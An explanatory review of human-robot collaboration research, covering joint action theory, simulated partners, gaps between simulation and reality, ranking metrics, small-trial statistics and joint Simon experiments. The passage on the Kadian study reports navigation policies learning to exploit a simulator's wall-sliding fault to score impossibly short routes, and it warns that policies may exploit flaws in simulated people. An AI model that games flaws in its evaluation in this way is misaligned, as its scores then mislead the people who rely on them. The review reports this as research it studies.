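# Human-AI collaboration in simulated environments and human-robot joint action: what carries over to real settings

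## Joint action, simulated partners and the two gaps between simulation and reality

Human-robot collaboration is the branch of robotics that studies people and robots working together on a task. Researchers do much of this work in simulation, where software replaces the robot, the room and often the person. Simulation is cheap and safe, but whether its results hold with a real robot and a real person depends on the task.

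One everyday example illustrates most of the ideas. A person is tidying a living room with a robot that has a wheeled base and a single arm. Cups stand on the table, books lie on the floor, and a blanket has slid off the sofa. The person gathers the books while the robot takes the cups to the kitchen. Now and then they meet in the doorway and one has to give way. The blanket is too big for either to fold alone, so they each take an end.

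### Acting together

Psychologists call this joint action. *Joint action* (Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich, 2006) defines it as a social interaction in which two or more individuals coordinate what they do in space and time and so change something in their environment. Roboticists have since borrowed this working definition. *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (Devin, Milliez and colleagues, 2016), which sets out what a robot needs to work with people, adds that the partners must also share a goal and an intention to reach it.

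A robot vacuum cleaner that steers round the person's feet while she sorts books is not yet tidying with her, just as strangers who avoid bumping into each other on a crowded pavement are not walking together. Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), which takes the pavement example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, gives a philosophical account of shared intention built out of ordinary individual intentions. To share an intention to tidy the living room, each partner must intend that the two of them tidy it. Each must also intend that this come about partly through the other's intention, and through sub-plans that mesh, with each responsive to the other. Each intention lasts, other things equal, only as long as the other's does, and all of this is more or less out in the open between them. Sub-plans mesh when all of them can succeed together. The standard example of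 failure, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, is a pair who both intend to paint the house, one of them green all over and the other purple all over. The sub-plans of a person who shelves books by author and a robot that shelves them by height conflict in the same way.

Roboticists can mostly set aside the question of whether a robot can intend anything. Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together, not necessary, and he allows that other mechanisms might serve the same function. Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues (2010), in *A Minimal Architecture for Joint Action*, go further and argue that very little is strictly necessary. Their example is someone lifting one handle of a picnic basket. She has to represent the goal (the basket in the car boot), her own task (raising this handle) and the fact that her task alone will not achieve the goal. They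 write this as ME + X, where X may be another agent or just some other force, so she need not think of X as having a mind.

Most joint action goes better when people do more than the minimum and also represent their partner's part of the task, predict what the partner will do next, and monitor whether things are going as they should. Vesper and colleagues cite evidence from piano duets. Two pianists kept time worst when each heard only their own playing, which shows the value of monitoring. Pianists also synchronised better with a recording of themselves than with one of somebody else, apparently because people predict movements by simulating them in their own motor system. If so, a robot arm that moves unlike any human arm is at a disadvantage as a partner, however well it does its own job. Devin and colleagues implement these abilities in robot software. Their system keeps a separate estimate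 of what each person believes about the room, so if the robot moves a cup while one of them is away in the kitchen, it can tell that person.

Knoblich, Butterfill and Sebanz (2011), in *Psychological Research on Joint Action*, divide coordination into two types. In planned coordination, each partner acts on a representation of the outcome and of their own part in it, as when one says, "I'll do the books, you take the cups." Emergent coordination arises without a plan, because perceiving another person's movement affects one's own, as when pedestrians fall into step. In one experiment they review, pairs of people in rocking chairs drifted into the same rhythm when they looked at each other, even though the chairs had different natural frequencies and the people were trying to keep their own pace. Folding the blanket would involve both types. The partners would agree to take an end each, then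 raise their hands at a shared tempo without planning it.

A crude simulator can test planned coordination because it can represent who does what. A simulator that moves its characters from square to square lacks the split-second timing and visible body movement that emergent coordination depends on.

Studies also differ in how much joint action they contain. In their survey *Human-Robot Collaboration*, Bütepage and Kragic (2017) distinguish instruction (a person tells the robot which cup to fetch), cooperation (the two split the room and work independently) and collaboration (each keeps adapting to the other). They found that most work on physical interaction at the time assumed instruction or cooperation.

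### Policies, rewards and simulators

The robot's behaviour comes from a policy: a rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot observes into its next action. Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The robot acts, a formula written by the researchers assigns a reward to the result (a point for each cup in the sink, say, and a deduction for a collision), and an algorithm adjusts the network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The quantity the algorithm tries to make as large as possible is the expected return, J, which is the average over many attempts of

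r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy can also learn by copying recorded demonstrations.

A simulator is a program that calculates, in small time steps, how each action changes the room and what the robot's sensors would register. Trial and error can take millions of attempts, and a real robot would break many cups along the way. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, describe simulators that run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time and at a fraction of the cost. They also stress repeatability. An experimenter can put every simulated cup back exactly where it was before trying a second method, which is not quite possible with real cups. Much robotics research never uses a physical robot, and *SymBridge* (2025) gives the reasons as efficiency,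 cost and safety.

Researchers also have to simulate the person, because training can take far more rounds than anyone would sit through. The simulated partner, software that plays the human's part, may be a copy of the robot's own policy (self-play), one of a varied set of partners (population training) or a character the researchers write. *PACT* (2026), a study of household robots that learn when to ask questions, uses ten simulated people with different profiles. For every simulated hour, the software generates what the person does from the profile, the time of day, the state of the house and that person's earlier behaviour. The researchers then compared the generated intentions with ones that real participants had recorded over several days, a check that is never done for many simulated partners.

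### Four kinds of test

Once a policy exists, researchers can test it in four ways, here in rising order of realism:

1. With a simulated partner. Everything is software, and a thousand tests cost hardly more than one.
2. With a real person at a keyboard. She sees the room on a screen and steers an avatar, a simulated human body, with keys or a mouse.
3. With a real person in virtual reality. A headset and hand controllers pass the movements of her head and hands to the avatar.
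4. With a real person and a physical robot, in a real room.

Keyboard and virtual-reality tests are both human-in-the-loop tests, in which a real person works with a simulated robot in simulated surroundings. At a keyboard, she makes real decisions and can change her mind or lose patience, but she picks up a book with one key press, so the test does not capture bending and reaching or their timing. Virtual reality restores reaching and glancing over the shoulder, but a blanket still has no weight and the robot cannot run over her foot.

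*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) compared how people did the same task in real buildings and in a simulation. Twenty-eight people guarded computer servers in two university buildings with the help of patrolling robots, half of them on foot in the actual buildings and half on screen in a replica. Scores did not differ significantly, but strategies did. People in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the video feeds, and they described the robots as something like security cameras or pagers. People on screen patrolled, and described the robots as assistants and teammates. The on-screen group also reported more mental effort and less physical effort. Fourteen people per group is too few to show that the scores were equal, and the researchers who sorted the interviews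 knew which group each person belonged to. Even so, the difference in physical effort probably affects how people plan, since walking is tiring and pressing a key is not. Dallas and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with headsets, in which people let a robot come closer in the real world than in virtual reality.

Adding a real person does not always make a test harder, either. *COOPERA* (2025) studied robots that learn a household's habits over time. When real people wrote down their intentions through a whole day, those intentions varied more than the simulated people's did, because of mood, weather and altered plans. Yet in live sessions the robot did no worse with real people than with simulated ones, and sometimes did better. After talking to the participants, the researchers attributed this to the sessions being short, so that people acted out their usual week from memory and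 left out much of its normal variation.

### What can go wrong, and where

Two gaps separate the simulated living room from the real one. The physical gap is the difference between simulated and real bodies, sensors, delays, contacts and objects. Aljalbout and colleagues catalogue its sources in detail. Simulators treat robot arms as perfectly rigid, assume that motors respond instantly, simplify friction and contact, ignore the drop in motor power as a battery drains, and produce cleaner images than real cameras do. The human-model gap is the difference between the simulated partner and the real people it represents.

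Suppose the robot has crossed the physical gap, so it sees the cups, grips them and rolls over the edge of the carpet without spilling. In training, its simulated partner always went for the nearest book and never touched a cup. The real person picks up the cup the robot is heading for, drinks what is left in it, and puts it back on the table because she wants a refill. The robot's arm works correctly, but the robot carries the cup to the sink.

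In the reverse case, the robot has trained with an excellent simulated partner, and it gives way in the doorway and leaves half-full cups alone. But it learned to grip using dry cups and textbook friction values, so the first wet glass slips out of its gripper.

The gaps can also make each other worse. If a real arm takes eight seconds to handle a cup and the simulated one took two, the person may get impatient and do it herself. The robot then has to respond to behavior it never encountered in training. A human-in-the-loop test with a fast simulated arm would miss this.

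Aljalbout and colleagues list human behaviour among the physical causes of the gap between simulation and reality, alongside battery drain and contact. They note that simulators usually reduce people to simplified agents with preset movements and basic reactions, and warn that a policy may learn to exploit the flaws in these agents. The classification makes sense from the robot's side, since the person is part of its surroundings. But unlike a carpet's friction, a person's behaviour changes in response to what the robot did earlier, such as moving clumsily a minute ago.

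Published tests often introduce both gaps at once, which makes it hard to identify the cause of a drop in performance. In *MATE* (2026), a humanoid robot had to fetch a bottle that its partner had put down. The partner was another humanoid in simulation and a person in the laboratory, who varied where and when she put the bottle down. The policy had not been trained on the real robot. It succeeded nine times out of ten in simulation and seven out of ten in reality. The difference could come from the robot's body, the person or chance. The person had also finished her part before the robot began, so the task required little coordination. *Cognition to Control* (2026) uses the same input variables for the partner in simulation and reality, which some other tests do not. A person and a humanoid carry a load together, and measurements of the person's motion replace those of the simulated carrier,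 while the policy stays unchanged. One policy trained this way succeeded in all five physical trials on two tasks and in four of five on a third. This is encouraging for carrying, where a partner mostly needs to know about motion, but the same inputs would not show, for example, that a person wants a drink refilled.

### Remedies, and what they leave out

Engineers have three standard remedies for the physical gap. In system identification, they measure the real system and set the simulator's masses, friction and delays to match. In domain randomisation, they train the policy on a wide range of values for friction, lighting, weight and delay, rather than a single estimate of each, in the hope that the real conditions fall within that range. In fine-tuning, they continue training a trained policy on data from the real robot.

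*HRIBench* (2026) trained a robot arm to do three tasks with a person, using 20 real demonstrations per task, and the arm succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. Training the same policy on simulated interactions first, then fine-tuning it on those demonstrations, raised this to 13 of 30, still fewer than half.

None of the three provides a realistic person. Measurement works for a carpet because a few numbers describe it well enough. Some things about people can be measured too. Dallas and colleagues timed each participant's walk and gave the avatar the same speed, but this did not make walking on a screen feel like walking. Several participants found the avatar maddeningly slow and said that it affected their planning.

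Randomisation can make the simulated partner faster, slower or clumsier, but it only varies behaviour that someone thought to include, which may not cover her leaving the room when the phone rings. Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019), in *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, list what partners can be unsure of: whether the other still wants to take part, whether they agree on how to go about it, and whether each knows that the other knows. A scripted partner who always tidies, at whatever speed, raises none of these doubts.

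Language models can improvise, but they still differ from the people they simulate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 real people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, with no robots involved. On a 100-point index of similarity to real users, people scored 92.7 when measured against one another, and the best model scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start and rarely objected to mistakes. The software serving them succeeded more often than it did with real people. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. The size of the error may differ in household tasks, but simulated partners seem likely to be too easy to work with there as well.

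Fine-tuning with real people comes closest to real conditions, but it is slow and expensive. Unlike the properties of a carpet, people's responses also change when the policy changes, so data recorded under the old policy begin to go out of date as soon as they are used to update it.

However, a simulated partner may not need to be realistic. Aljalbout and colleagues make this point about physics. They distinguish the difference between the simulated and real environments from the performance gap, |J_sim − J_real|, which is the difference in one policy's expected return between simulation and reality. A robust policy can keep the performance gap small even when the environments differ greatly. The same could hold for people, and the bottle and carrying results suggest that it sometimes does, at least in tasks that leave the person few choices, unlike tidying a living room.

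## How a simulated result is compared with a real one

Suppose a team has trained four policies for the tidying robot and wants to install the best one. In simulation, the policies put away 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the cups. On a real robot in a real living room, they put away 50, 40, 30 and 20 per cent. The simulated rates were all 40 percentage points too high, but they ranked the policies in the correct order, so the team could still have used them to choose the best one.

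### Score drop, correlation and rank

The simplest measure is the score drop, the simulated score minus the real one. Each tidying policy loses 40 points. To summarise several policies, researchers average the drops. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which compares surgical robot policies in simulation and on a real machine, calls this average the mean bias error:

MBE = (1/N) Σ (Sᵢ − Rᵢ)

Here N is the number of paired scores, and Sᵢ and Rᵢ are the simulated and real scores of policy i. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the mean bias, so a simulator that overrates half the policies by 20 points and underrates the rest by 20 has a mean bias of zero. Many studies therefore also give the mean absolute error, which ignores the signs and would be 20 points in this example.

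Correlation measures whether the policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality. The usual version is Pearson's:

r = Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[ Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² ]

S̄ and R̄ are the average simulated and real scores. For the tidying policies these are 75 and 35, and the differences from the average are +15, +5, −5 and −15 in both simulation and reality. The top of the fraction is 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 = 500, the bottom is √(500 × 500) = 500, and r = 1. Subtracting the averages removes the 40-point drop between simulation and reality, so the drop doesn't affect r. A change of scale doesn't affect it either. Real scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6 per cent would also give a correlation of 1, even though the robot would hardly ever put a cup away.

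A simulator can also predict scores closely but rank policies wrongly. If four policies score 90, 91, 92 and 93 in simulation and 93, 92, 91 and 90 in reality, the simulator is off by only two points on average, but the correlation is r = −1, and anyone who picks the policy with the highest simulated score gets the one that performs worst in reality.

Rank agreement looks only at the order. Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks, and without ties it simplifies to

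ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between a policy's two ranks. Kendall's tau takes every pair of policies, subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order, and divides by the total.

If the middle two tidying policies swap places in reality, ρ falls to 0.8 and tau to 0.67, whether their real scores differ by one point or 25. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore adds a third measure, the mean maximum rank violation. This is the largest real difference in score between a policy and any other that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, averaged over all policies. With real scores of 50, 30, 31 and 20, the result is 0.005. With 50, 20, 45 and 10, it is 0.125, because the scores of the two swapped policies now differ by 25 points.

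Which measure matters depends on how the simulation will be used. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) distinguishes two uses of simulated people. To screen conditions before a human study, they only need to produce the same ordering of conditions as real people. To replace the study, they must also reproduce the size of the differences between conditions and the overall level of the results. The Habitat 3.0 researchers, who simulate a person and a robot in a house, make a claim about order.

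### Few methods prove little

A simulation can rank policies in the same order as real tests by chance. The probability of this is 1 in 2 with two policies, 1 in 6 with three, 1 in 24 with four and 1 in 120 with five. Running more trials per policy does not lower it, since they only measure the same few policies more precisely.

*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compares the results of five robot policies over 3,876 simulated episodes with published results from real robots. Kendall's tau was 0.60, meaning that the simulation put eight of the ten pairs of policies in the right order. A random ordering would do at least that well about 12 per cent of the time. The study also tried a simulated score that counts only conditions in which a reference solution succeeds. Tau was again 0.60. The rank violation was 0.056 instead of 0.064, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference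 ran from −0.09 to +0.10, so five policies were too few to show which score better predicts real results.

Researchers can get more data points by adding tasks, but that changes what the correlation measures. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.9686 and a mean absolute error of about four points over 22 pairings of a robot and a task. But the newer experiments train one model for each task, so they mostly show that the simulator separates easy tasks from hard ones, which is a weaker result than separating good methods from bad ones. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) avoids this problem by correlating results across policies within one kind of task. It finds a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98 against 752 real picking tasks. The correlations for opening and closing things, which had fewer real trials, are positive but much less certain.

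### Two comparisons with real robots

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested how well the Habitat simulator predicted a small wheeled robot's navigation. They set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three arrangements, and scanned each arrangement into the simulator. They then ran each of nine navigation policies three times on the same five routes in each arrangement, both in the room and in the simulator. Of the 810 runs, the 405 in the room took 40.5 hours and the 405 in the simulator took under a minute.

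A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.18. For a second score, which also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603. On this score, nine of the 36 possible pairs of policies changed order between simulation and reality.

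Much of the trouble came from how Habitat handled collisions with walls. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, as many video games do, instead of stopping it. The program then measured the step as a straight line from start to finish, even where that line passed through the wall. Policies learned to use this to cut corners, and some of their routes were measured as shorter than the shortest possible one. The real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact.

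Kadian and colleagues kept the nine policies fixed and changed the simulator they were tested in. They tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. With sliding off and no movement error, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for the route score, and the reversals fell from nine to five. The published route scores also imply that simulated scores averaged about 10 points above the real ones in the original simulator and about 5 points below them in the adjusted one.

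The setting with no movement error worked best, which is odd because real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error was wrong. They also chose the settings using the same room and nine policies that they used to calculate the final correlations, so the improvement might be smaller with new policies. Still, the wall-sliding was a real fault, and policies may exploit similar faults in simulated people.

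*H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods for teaching robots from videos of people. The four tasks were putting a mug on a plate, stacking bowls, fitting a toy donut onto a peg and putting three blocks in a box. Simulated and real success correlated at 0.971 when the methods learned from robot demonstrations alone, and at 0.894 when they also learned from human videos.

To obtain these correlations, Xiao and colleagues trained separate policies for the simulator and the real robot, using simulated robot demonstrations for one and real ones for the other. This tested whether training methods rank similarly in both settings, not whether a policy trained in simulation works on a real robot. They also pooled all 16 combinations of method and task, because rank statistics are unstable with only four methods per task. But pooling can hide ranking errors within each task.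 Suppose two methods score 90 and 80 on an easy task in simulation but 80 and 90 in reality, and 20 and 10 on a hard task in simulation but 10 and 20 in reality. The pooled correlation is 0.96, although the better method in simulation is the worse one in reality on both tasks.

Xiao and colleagues also calculated rank violations within each task. With human videos, the mug task had none and bowl stacking had the most, at 0.171. That is a serious error for anyone choosing a method for stacking, and the pooled 0.894 does not show it. Much of the disagreement came from AMPLIFY, a method that relies on smooth, consistent movements. A motion planner produced the demonstrations in simulation, but in the laboratory people steered the arm by hand and moved less evenly.

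Neither study has a human partner. In the navigation study a person only supervised, and the people in H2RBench appear as demonstrators.

### What a partner adds

People learn the task and how the robot behaves as they work with it, so a human-robot team's score in a real setting depends on when the researchers measured it.

People also differ widely in skill. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) uses a moon-landing video game in which one partner fires the main engine and the other the side thrusters. In a pilot study, 20 newcomers flew the craft alone. Their scores averaged 77, and the standard deviation was 211 because people tended to land either reliably or hardly ever. Ordinary software pilots averaged 286 with a standard deviation of 8. If a few good players happen to be assigned policy A,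 their skill could easily outweigh any difference between A and B.

An AI teammate can be judged by people's ratings or by the team's score, and the two may not agree. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found a correlation of 0.350 between them in a game. Excluding an obviously bad teammate that acted at random lowered the correlation to 0.203, which means the score accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, found that ranking teammates by rating and by score gave generally consistent orders in the cooking game Overcooked. The relationship may therefore depend on the game, so a study needs to record both measures.

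Good study designs can reduce the effects of player skill, practice and knowing which policy is which. Wang and colleagues obtained usable data from 145 people, each of whom played one-minute rounds with all seven policies in two kitchens, so a skilled player raised every policy's score. The researchers randomised the order so that no policy always benefited from practice, and identified the policies only by the colour of a chef's hat. Table tennis researchers have also used blind evaluation. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) also hid the policies' names and randomised the order for its 130 students, but each student played with only two policies, the researchers' own and one of four rivals. This asks less of participants, but allows only indirect comparisons between the rivals.

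A solo baseline shows whether the partner helps at all. In the study that Simmons and colleagues have planned, 100 people will each play 20 rounds alone, 20 with each of four types of partner in random order, and 20 alone again. The change between the solo blocks will show how much they improved with practice. The researchers will also train ten copies of each type, in case one training run turns out unusually well. Their statistical model then separates the sources of a score:

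score = average + type of partner + person's skill + luck of the training run + remaining noise

Simulated test partners must be new to the policy, but Simmons and colleagues show that using new individuals is not enough. They tested every policy with partners it had never met. Policies from two standard forms of population training scored 35 and 48 points lower when those partners came from a different training procedure than when they came from the familiar one. The same concern applies to real people, whose behavior comes from something quite different from the familiar training procedure.

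Comparing a simulation directly with a real room is also difficult because people who have done the task on a screen bring that experience into the room. In their server-guarding experiment, Dallas and colleagues randomly assigned each person to either the simulated or the real version, gave them three 15-minute trials, and compared performance only on the last, when it had had time to settle. This design leaves differences in skill between the two groups in the data.

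### Reading small numbers of trials

Sessions with people and physical robots are slow, so researchers often run just ten trials per policy. If policy A completed 8 of 10 handovers and policy B completed 5 of 10, the difference could be due to chance.

Fisher's exact test starts from the total, 13 successes in 20 trials. If the policies were equally good, all 77,520 ways of arranging those successes among the trials would be equally likely. A gets at least 8 successes in 13,560 of them, and B does in another 13,560. The chance of a gap this large in either direction is therefore 27,120 / 77,520, or 35 per cent, so ten trials of each policy provide very little evidence of a difference here. The chance would be 2 per cent with 9 successes against 3, and below 1 per cent with 40 out of 50 against 25 out of 50.

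A few trials give only a rough estimate of a single policy's success rate. If a policy succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95 per cent interval for its true success rate runs from 44 to 97 per cent. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports intervals of this kind for policies tested from 20 starting positions per task. With 20 trials, 16 successes would still give an interval of 56 to 94 per cent. A small study that finds no significant drop from simulation to reality therefore does not show that there is none.

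Fisher's test assumes independent trials. Ten handovers with the same person are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes a result look more certain than it is. If ten people each try both policies once, the two results should be compared within each person. Suppose six people succeed only with A, one succeeds only with B, and three get the same result with both. Only the seven whose results differ help show which policy is better. If the policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to one, in either direction, would occur in 16 of 128 cases, or 12.5 per cent, so this result does not meet the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance.

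### Has anyone measured agreement with real partners?

Hardly anyone has tested a range of methods first with simulated partners and then with real people and a physical robot, though work from 2025 and 2026 reports several robot-only correlations like those above. Even for software partners, Simmons and colleagues write that researchers have rarely tested whether rankings from simulated partners hold with people.

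Wang and colleagues tested on screen whether methods rank in the same order by score with simulated partners as with real people. They compared five of their Overcooked methods, using three kinds of simulated partner. The table gives the Spearman correlation with the ranking from real people in each kitchen.

| Simulated partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to have varied preferences | 0.90 | 1.00 |
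| Trained to imitate recorded players | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The choice of simulated partner evidently has a large effect on how methods rank. In Counter Circuit, the method that ranked first with self-play partners ranked fourth with people. The varied partners best matched the results with people, but Wang and colleagues proposed them, and the comparison covers only five methods in two kitchens. Plain self-play came last in every ranking, so the rankings differ only in how they order the other four methods. The people also played on a screen, so the test covers the human-model gap but not the physical one.

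There is more evidence for software that talks to customers, though these studies involve no robots. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the software fixed and changed only the language model playing the customer. The software's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two versions of one model. Zhou and colleagues, whose simulated customers were too cooperative, also grouped tasks by difficulty and compared success with simulated and real customers in each group. The average gap was about 10 points for the best model in their main comparison and 22 for the worst. Separate groups of real people differed from one another by about 8 points, so the best model had little room to improve on this measure, even though its conversations were not very lifelike. In a small check, *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025) found broadly similar outcomes with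 simulated and real collaborators, though the real ones asked more clarifying questions.

For household robots, researchers have mostly checked whether the simulated people themselves are plausible, as with the residents' daily intentions in *PACT*. But a simulated resident with plausible intentions could still answer a robot's questions more patiently than a real one would, and that could change which method of asking performs best.

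Simmons and colleagues plan a study that should compare the rankings directly, but they have not yet reported results with human partners. The study will also rank only four types of partner, so the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

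## Experiments with robots as partners, in person, on screen and in virtual reality

Researchers who test how people work with a simulated robot assume that people react to it much as they would to the same robot in the room. Some of these reactions last a few milliseconds, and people never notice them. Others are easy to see, such as how long people wait for the robot, how far away they stand and whether they do what it asks.

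### Do people represent a robot's part of the task?

People who share a task often keep track of their partner's part as well as their own. To test whether they do this with robots, psychologists often use the joint Simon task, which Sebanz, Knoblich and Prinz introduced in 2003.

The task grew out of a finding about people working alone. In the original task, people press a left key when a square appears on a screen and a right key when a diamond appears. The shapes appear at random on either side, and their position doesn't affect which key is correct. People are still slower when a square appears on the right, because its position draws them towards the right key. This delay is called the Simon effect. It usually disappears when people have only the left key and respond to squares while ignoring diamonds, because there is no competing response.

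When a second person sits on the participant's right and answers the diamonds with the right key, her delay in answering squares on that side returns, even though her own task hasn't changed. Sebanz and her co-workers concluded that the participant represents her partner's key press alongside her own, so a square on his side partly activates his response, which she has to overcome.

Stenzel, Chinellato and colleagues (2013), in *How deeply do we include robotic agents in the self?*, gave the second person's place to a robot, a humanoid torso with cameras for eyes and a three-fingered hand. Each trial ran as follows:

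1. A dot appears in the middle of the screen for 250 milliseconds.
2. A square or a diamond appears to the left or right of it for another 250 milliseconds.
3. If it is a square, the person, who sits on the left, presses her key. If it is a diamond, the robot lowers one finger onto its own key. They have 1.8 seconds to respond.
4. The dot turns green for a correct response or red for a mistake, and the next trial starts after a pause of just under two seconds.

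Every participant did 512 of these trials. An experimenter behind a panel triggered the robot's responses, and the robot did not recognise the shapes itself. The experimenter heard a tone through headphones whenever the robot was due to respond, then pressed a button that moved its finger. This gave the robot a humanlike average reaction time of 371 milliseconds. The robot also made two mistakes in every block of 128 trials, as a person might.

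Stenzel and colleagues analysed data from 47 students, who were on average 5 milliseconds slower when the square appeared on the robot's side. The difference was statistically reliable but very small, less than a third of the time an ordinary computer monitor shows a single frame. Averaging over hundreds of trials makes it detectable.

The effect also depended on what people believed about the robot. Stenzel, Chinellato and colleagues (2012) report in *When Humanoid Robots Become Human-Like Interaction Partners*, the original paper on this experiment, that they described the robot to some participants as working in a biologically inspired, humanlike way and to others as a purely deterministic machine. The effect appeared only in the first group, although the robot was the same.

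Afterwards the students showed how close they felt to the robot by choosing one of six pictures of two circles, which ranged from far apart to strongly overlapping. On average they picked circles near each other but not touching. With human partners, people who feel closer tend to show a larger effect, but here the correlation between closeness and the size of the effect was −0.22 and not significant. Among the women it was −0.55, so those with a larger effect tended to feel less close to the robot. This result comes from only 24 people and needs repeating, but a questionnaire cannot replace the reaction-time measure.

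Other robots have produced the effect too. Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019), in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, had 53 people and a robot answer by turning their heads. People took 431 milliseconds when the sides matched and 446 when they did not. Before the task, each person had moved their head in time with the robot in one session and deliberately out of time in another, which made no difference to the effect. Cavicchi, Abubshait and colleagues (2025), in *Can humanoid robots be used as a cognitive offloading tool?*, review an experiment in which the partner was only a picture of a human or robotic hand. The effect was equally large with both, and they list three later studies with similar results.

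Some experiments with machine partners found no joint Simon effect. In 2008, Tsai and colleagues told people that they were sharing the task with either someone in another room or a computer, and found the effect only when people believed their partner was human. *Neuroimaging of the joint Simon effect with believed biological and non-biological co-actors* later reported the effect with both kinds of partner, but not when people worked alone.

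### What the joint Simon effect measures

Dolk, Hommel and colleagues (2014) argue in *The joint Simon effect* that the effect comes from referential coding rather than from representing a partner, which would make the conflicting results easier to understand. To respond at the right moment, a person has to tell her own action apart from similar events nearby, and location is the easiest way to do so. She therefore begins to think of her key as the left one, and once "left" is part of how she represents her response, a square on the right interferes with it. Any sufficiently noticeable event beside her could have this result, even if nothing with a mind or a task caused it.

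Several findings in their review support this. When two partners cross their hands, so that the person on the left works the right-hand key, the effect depends on where the key is, not where the person sits. Autistic participants, who might be expected to have more trouble representing other people's minds, showed the same effect as other participants. But the effect shrinks or vanishes when the partner is intimidating or the two compete, which suggests the social situation has some influence.

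The result of the experiment with the two descriptions of the robot fits two explanations. People may represent a robot's actions only if they think it has humanlike abilities. But referential coding also predicts a larger effect when people see the robot as more like themselves, because they then find it harder to distinguish it from themselves.

Dolk and colleagues found in 2013 that a decorative Japanese cat with a waving paw, placed beside a person working alone, produced a joint Simon effect of 19 milliseconds. *Joint Simon effects for non-human co-actors* (Stenzel and Liepelt, 2015) compared several on-screen partners in four experiments with 32 people each. Every participant worked with a human hand and with one non-human partner.

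| Non-human partner | Effect with the human hand | Effect with the non-human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Waving cat | 9 ms | 6 ms |
| Scrambled pattern, always visible | 9 ms | 9 ms |
| Small scrambled pattern, shown briefly | 10 ms | 7 ms |
| Wooden hand | 7 ms | 7 ms |

None of the differences between the human hand and the alternative partner was significant. The result in the last row contradicts a well-known 2007 experiment by Tsai and Brass, which found the effect with a human hand but not with a wooden one. The partner's timing had a clearer influence than its appearance. In three of the four experiments, the effect was larger when the partner moved only in response to its own cue than when it moved continuously. In the wooden-hand experiment, for example, the effect was 9 milliseconds with turn-taking and 5 without.

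Participants in these experiments never did the task alone, so the results cannot show how much of the delay came from having a partner. The cat's effect also appears only under some conditions. In *The influence of the Japanese waving cat*, Puffe, Dittrich and Klauer (2017) placed a physical cat figurine next to 90 people who responded to sounds, divided into four groups. The cat waved noisily, waved silently, stayed still while a hidden second cat made the noise, or stayed still and silent. The effect appeared only in the groups that heard a cat. It did not appear in a second experiment, where people responded to images. A noticeable object is evidently not enough to produce the effect, and what counts as noticeable depends on the task.

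Researchers still disagree on the explanation. *Does implicit mentalizing involve the representation of others' mental state content?* used an altered version of the task, and its results cast doubt on whether the effect survives such changes. *To Merge or not*, published in 2026, still treats the task as a measure of how far people represent a partner's actions, but acknowledges conflicting evidence.

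Even if that interpretation is right, the task involves very little collaboration. *Inter-brain ERPs alignment during a joint Simon task* points out that the partners can perform efficiently without coordinating with each other. Cavicchi and colleagues conclude that sharing the task with a robot does not improve people's performance, because they still have to deal with as much information as they would alone.

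*Collaborating with a robot biases human spatial attention* (2025) used a task that requires coordination. Thirty people each took turns with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, pulling opposite ends of a steel wire to saw through a bar of soap. The robot's arms gave way when the person pulled, so each partner's movement affected the other's. The study found that this collaboration biased people's spatial attention. An experiment that only shows a robot's hand on a screen cannot test this effect, because the hand cannot pull on the wire.

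### Waiting, overlapping and getting in step

In a longer task, people notice a partner's timing mainly when they have to wait. Researchers call a team fluent when the partners' actions fit together well in time, and they usually measure this in four ways. Human idle time and robot idle time are how long each partner waits. Concurrent activity is how long both work at the same time. Functional delay is the gap between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's next action.

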